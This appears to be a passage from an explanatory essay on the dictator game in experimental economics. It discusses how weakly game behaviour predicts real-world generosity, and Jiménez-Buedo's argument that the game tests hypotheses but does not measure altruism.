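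Levitt and List drew the opposite lesson from the same data. Students who had never donated to the university's funds gave away 60 per cent of their money in class, and those who donated nothing in the following two years had given away more than half. Both interpretations are right, because the classroom experiment ranked students by generosity better than chance but greatly overstated how much the less generous ones give in ordinary life.

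Research on other groups is mixed. Franzen and Pointner describe a study in which teachers in Uganda who gave more as dictators also spent slightly more time teaching. In another study, volunteer firefighters gave more than people who hadn't volunteered, but the firefighters who gave more did not turn out for more fires. Among indigenous people in Bolivia, behaviour in dictator and ultimatum games was unrelated to how much food they shared day to day. Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez (2019) compared people's choices in several games with their behaviour in the field and their reports of past behaviour. The choices in the games explained little of either.

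### Does the game measure altruism?

If giving in the game only weakly predicts generosity elsewhere, it is fair to ask what the size of a gift measures. Colin Camerer and Ernst Fehr answered in a 2004 guide for social scientists that dictator games "measure pure altruism". They also wrote that experimental games in general can measure social preferences, whichever theory of those preferences turns out to be most accurate.

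Jiménez-Buedo (2026) disagrees in *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*. She argues that the game is a useful tool for testing hypotheses but doesn't measure any defined quantity. Her argument rests on what philosophers call the problem of coordination, which is how to connect a measuring procedure to the concept it is supposed to measure. For example, early scientists had neither a good thermometer nor a clear idea of temperature. They developed the two together, using improvements in each to refine the other.

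Jiménez-Buedo sees little of this in research on the dictator game. Engel, for instance, calls the size of the gift "generosity" without explaining what that means, yet pooling hundreds of treatments makes sense as measurement only if they all measure the same thing. One could define generosity as whatever the game measures, and she accepts that such a circular definition can be a reasonable start, as it was for temperature, provided later work improves on it. But researchers have collected a vast amount of data with little theory about what the gifts represent, and different teams treat the same behaviour as evidence of altruism, fairness or obedience to norms.

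Researchers can test a hypothesis without such a theory. Jiménez-Buedo gives the example of an experiment in postwar Bosnia by Sam Whitt and Rick Wilson, in which dictators gave more to people of their own ethnic group than to others. The difference is evidence of ethnic bias whether the gifts came from altruism, guilt or habit. Similarly, List could show that a taking option reduces giving without first deciding why people give.

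Comparisons between groups of people are riskier. Women give slightly more than men in the dictator game, but concluding that they are more generous requires assuming that the game measures generosity and that the result holds outside it. Players may not even understand the game in the same way. Jiménez-Buedo's main example is Joseph Henrich's ultimatum experiment with the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, who often offered only about 20 per cent and almost never refused an offer. Henrich's interviews suggested that recipients saw a low offer as bad luck in a game of chance, not as an insult. It is more plausible that the Machiguenga were following different norms from people in Los Angeles than that they were less sensitive to norms. But a researcher who treated the offers as a measure of that sensitivity would have to conclude that they were less sensitive.

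Levitt and List describe a similar case among the Orma of Kenya. The Orma recognised a public good game as a version of the *harambee*, a collection that households make for projects such as a road or a school, and then contributed generously. The instructions were almost identical in every participating society, but the experimenters couldn't standardise what the game reminded people of.

Camerer and Fehr's claim about pure altruism is hard to defend now. Dictators who pay to leave the game, or who stop giving once they can take, do not act as if they care only about both players' payoffs. The broader claim, that games can measure social preferences of some kind, is easier to defend. Jiménez-Buedo accepts that assigning values to the parameters of a theoretical model would count as measurement, and some economists do this when they estimate Fehr and Schmidt's α and β from a series of choices.

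These parameters, however, change with the setting. Estimates of α, the dislike of being behind, are much higher in strategic games than when one person decides alone. Without a theory of how the setting affects them, the estimates aren't a reliable measure of a person's preferences. Models that include norms or social image are attempts at such a theory, but researchers haven't agreed on one.

The letters in Cologne and Bern are evidence that a gift can still carry some information about the person who made it, even if nobody can say precisely what it measures. Franzen and Pointner do not call this information altruism, because people who returned the letter may have felt watched by their family, friends or the postal service, and the same wish to appear fair could have led them to give money in the laboratory.
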